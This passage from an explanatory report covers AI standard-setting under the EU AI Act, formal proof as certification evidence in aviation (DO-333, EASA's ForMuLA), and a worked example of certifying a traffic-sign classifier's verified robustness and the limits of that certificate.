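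Others make similar criticisms. Cofone (2026) writes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body that the leading AI companies would fund. Taylor objects that this would place the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for more independent and participatory oversight of standards and assessments.

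The European Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points to safeguards. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and the EU pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests to take part. On average, the consumer organisation receives €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation receives €366,000. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI.

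Companies know best how their products work and what a test would cost, but most of the expertise in formal verification is elsewhere. Of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, universities and public research institutes built twelve, and an unaffiliated developer built the other. Expertise also doesn't settle every question. An engineer can measure how much accuracy a network loses when the limit rises from 2/255 to 8/255, but whether road users should accept the weaker guarantee of the lower limit is a decision about risk, and the maker gains from the easier limit. Publishing who proposed each limit, and who employs them, would take the committee little effort and would let readers judge the choice.

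### Aviation, where proof already counts as evidence

Aviation authorities accepted mathematical proof as certification evidence before anyone applied it to neural networks. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gained a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, in 2011. The supplement lets a company replace some tests with a proof if it justifies that the method is sound. The company must also show that the proof applies to the software on the aircraft, or test what the proof leaves out.

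In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a report on applying this approach to machine learning. Their example was a convolutional network that predicts a mechanical component's remaining useful life, the time until it needs repair or replacement. Its inputs are measurements over time, including wear indicators calculated from sensor data, and information about the flight.

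The team turned engineering requirements into properties that a verifier could check. One was stability, which requires that a limited measurement error change the estimate by only a limited amount. Another was monotonicity, which requires that the estimate not rise when the signs of wear get worse. Suppose the network predicts 120 hours when a vibration indicator reads 0.4. A verifier could then check whether any reading from 0.4 to 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, gives an estimate above 120. If it proves that none does, the property holds on that whole range.

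These specifications resemble those for ACAS Xu in that each input is a physical quantity. The proofs apply only around chosen operating points, not to every possible flight history. A general rule that more wear never means a longer life compares two runs of the same network. The competition's old specification language could not express such a comparison, but version 2.0 can, according to Ladner and colleagues.

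The two properties also don't cover accuracy. A network that answered "ten hours" to every input would satisfy both, since its estimate would be stable and would never rise with wear. The maker still has to compare predictions with components that wore out, and show that the data represent the aircraft in service. ForMuLA therefore supports using proof for part of an assurance case. Its example was a maintenance aid, for which a wrong answer is usually less urgent than in flight control.

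The detailed process for certifying machine learning in aviation is supposed to come from ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard by EUROCAE and SAE International, the main aviation standards organisations in Europe and the United States. After several delays, it was still a draft at the end of 2025. It is planned to cover models that finish learning before installation, so the installed version does not change. EASA released its first general proposals on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025, after years of publishing non-binding guidance.

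The AI Act leaves EASA in charge. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out, the 2026 amendment added a clause to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation law. The clause requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components under those articles. These requirements include Article 15, so adversarial examples will have to be considered in aviation too, through its own procedures and authorities.

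### A traffic-sign classifier on the examiner's desk

Suppose a company claims that its traffic-sign classifier has 60% certified accuracy at 2/255, and asks a certification body for a voluntary product certificate. The company can't use the AI Act's procedure, because cars, like aircraft, are still approved under their own sector's rules.

The examiner asks for the weights and collects 10,000 labelled pictures that the company has never seen. The network classifies 8,500 of them correctly without an attack. A sound verifier proves 6,000 of these safe at 2/255, finds counterexamples for 2,000, and runs out of time on the other 500. The claim holds, and robust accuracy on this collection is between 60% and 65%, depending on the undecided pictures.

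The examiner could certify that

- the network in one particular file, identified by a digital fingerprint, classifies those 6,000 pictures correctly under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value;
- on new pictures from the same source, the share with such a guarantee should be within about one percentage point of 60%;
- the company installs that same file, with the same preprocessing, in the product;
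- a named version of the verifier produced the results, and a second verifier or a proof checker confirmed them.

The record should also include the software that runs the network, because rounding can change borderline results. If the car uses a different chip, the examiner needs a bound on the rounding differences.

The evidence would not support a certificate for any of the following:

- *Resistance to stickers, dirt or low sun.* These can change pixel values by far more than two steps. An attacker at the roadside also can't control individual pixels so finely, so the guarantee mainly covers small sensor errors and someone who tampers with the digital picture.
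- *Safety at 8/255.* A proof at the smaller limit gives no information about changes beyond it.
- *Every type of sign.* If 400 of the pictures show stop signs and the verifier proved only 120 of them, certified accuracy for stop signs is 30%. The examiner should report each class separately.
- *A 60% chance of withstanding an attack.* The percentage describes pictures drawn at random. An attacker can choose the sign, and will choose one on which the network fails.
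- *Safe driving.* The braking system, the map and the driver are outside the specification.

Three months later the company retrains the network on pictures of snow-covered signs. The 6,000 proofs were about the old weights, so none of them applies to the retrained network. It may well be better, but the examiner can't infer that from the old results.

Repeating the proofs mostly takes computing time. At an average of 30 seconds per picture, 10,000 pictures take about three and a half days on one machine, or just over eight hours on ten. Some of the old work might also be reusable. Suppose the verifier had shown that the correct class leads by at least 0.5 everywhere in a perturbation set. If a new calculation shows that the update changes that lead by no more than 0.2 anywhere in the set, the lead is still at least 0.3 and the guarantee still holds. This works only for small updates. Attack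 tests are harder to renew, because each update may require a new adaptive attack.

To allow for updates, the certificate could cover a procedure under which the company releases new weights only if a verifier again proves at least 60% overall and an agreed minimum for each type of sign. An independent laboratory would run the check before each release and issue a result for that file. It would need new pictures each time, so that the company couldn't tune the network to them. For products to which the AI Act's procedure applies, this arrangement might fit the Act's exemption for changes that the maker determined in advance. However, the exemption is for systems that continue to learn after sale, and it is unclear whether a retrained file from the maker counts.
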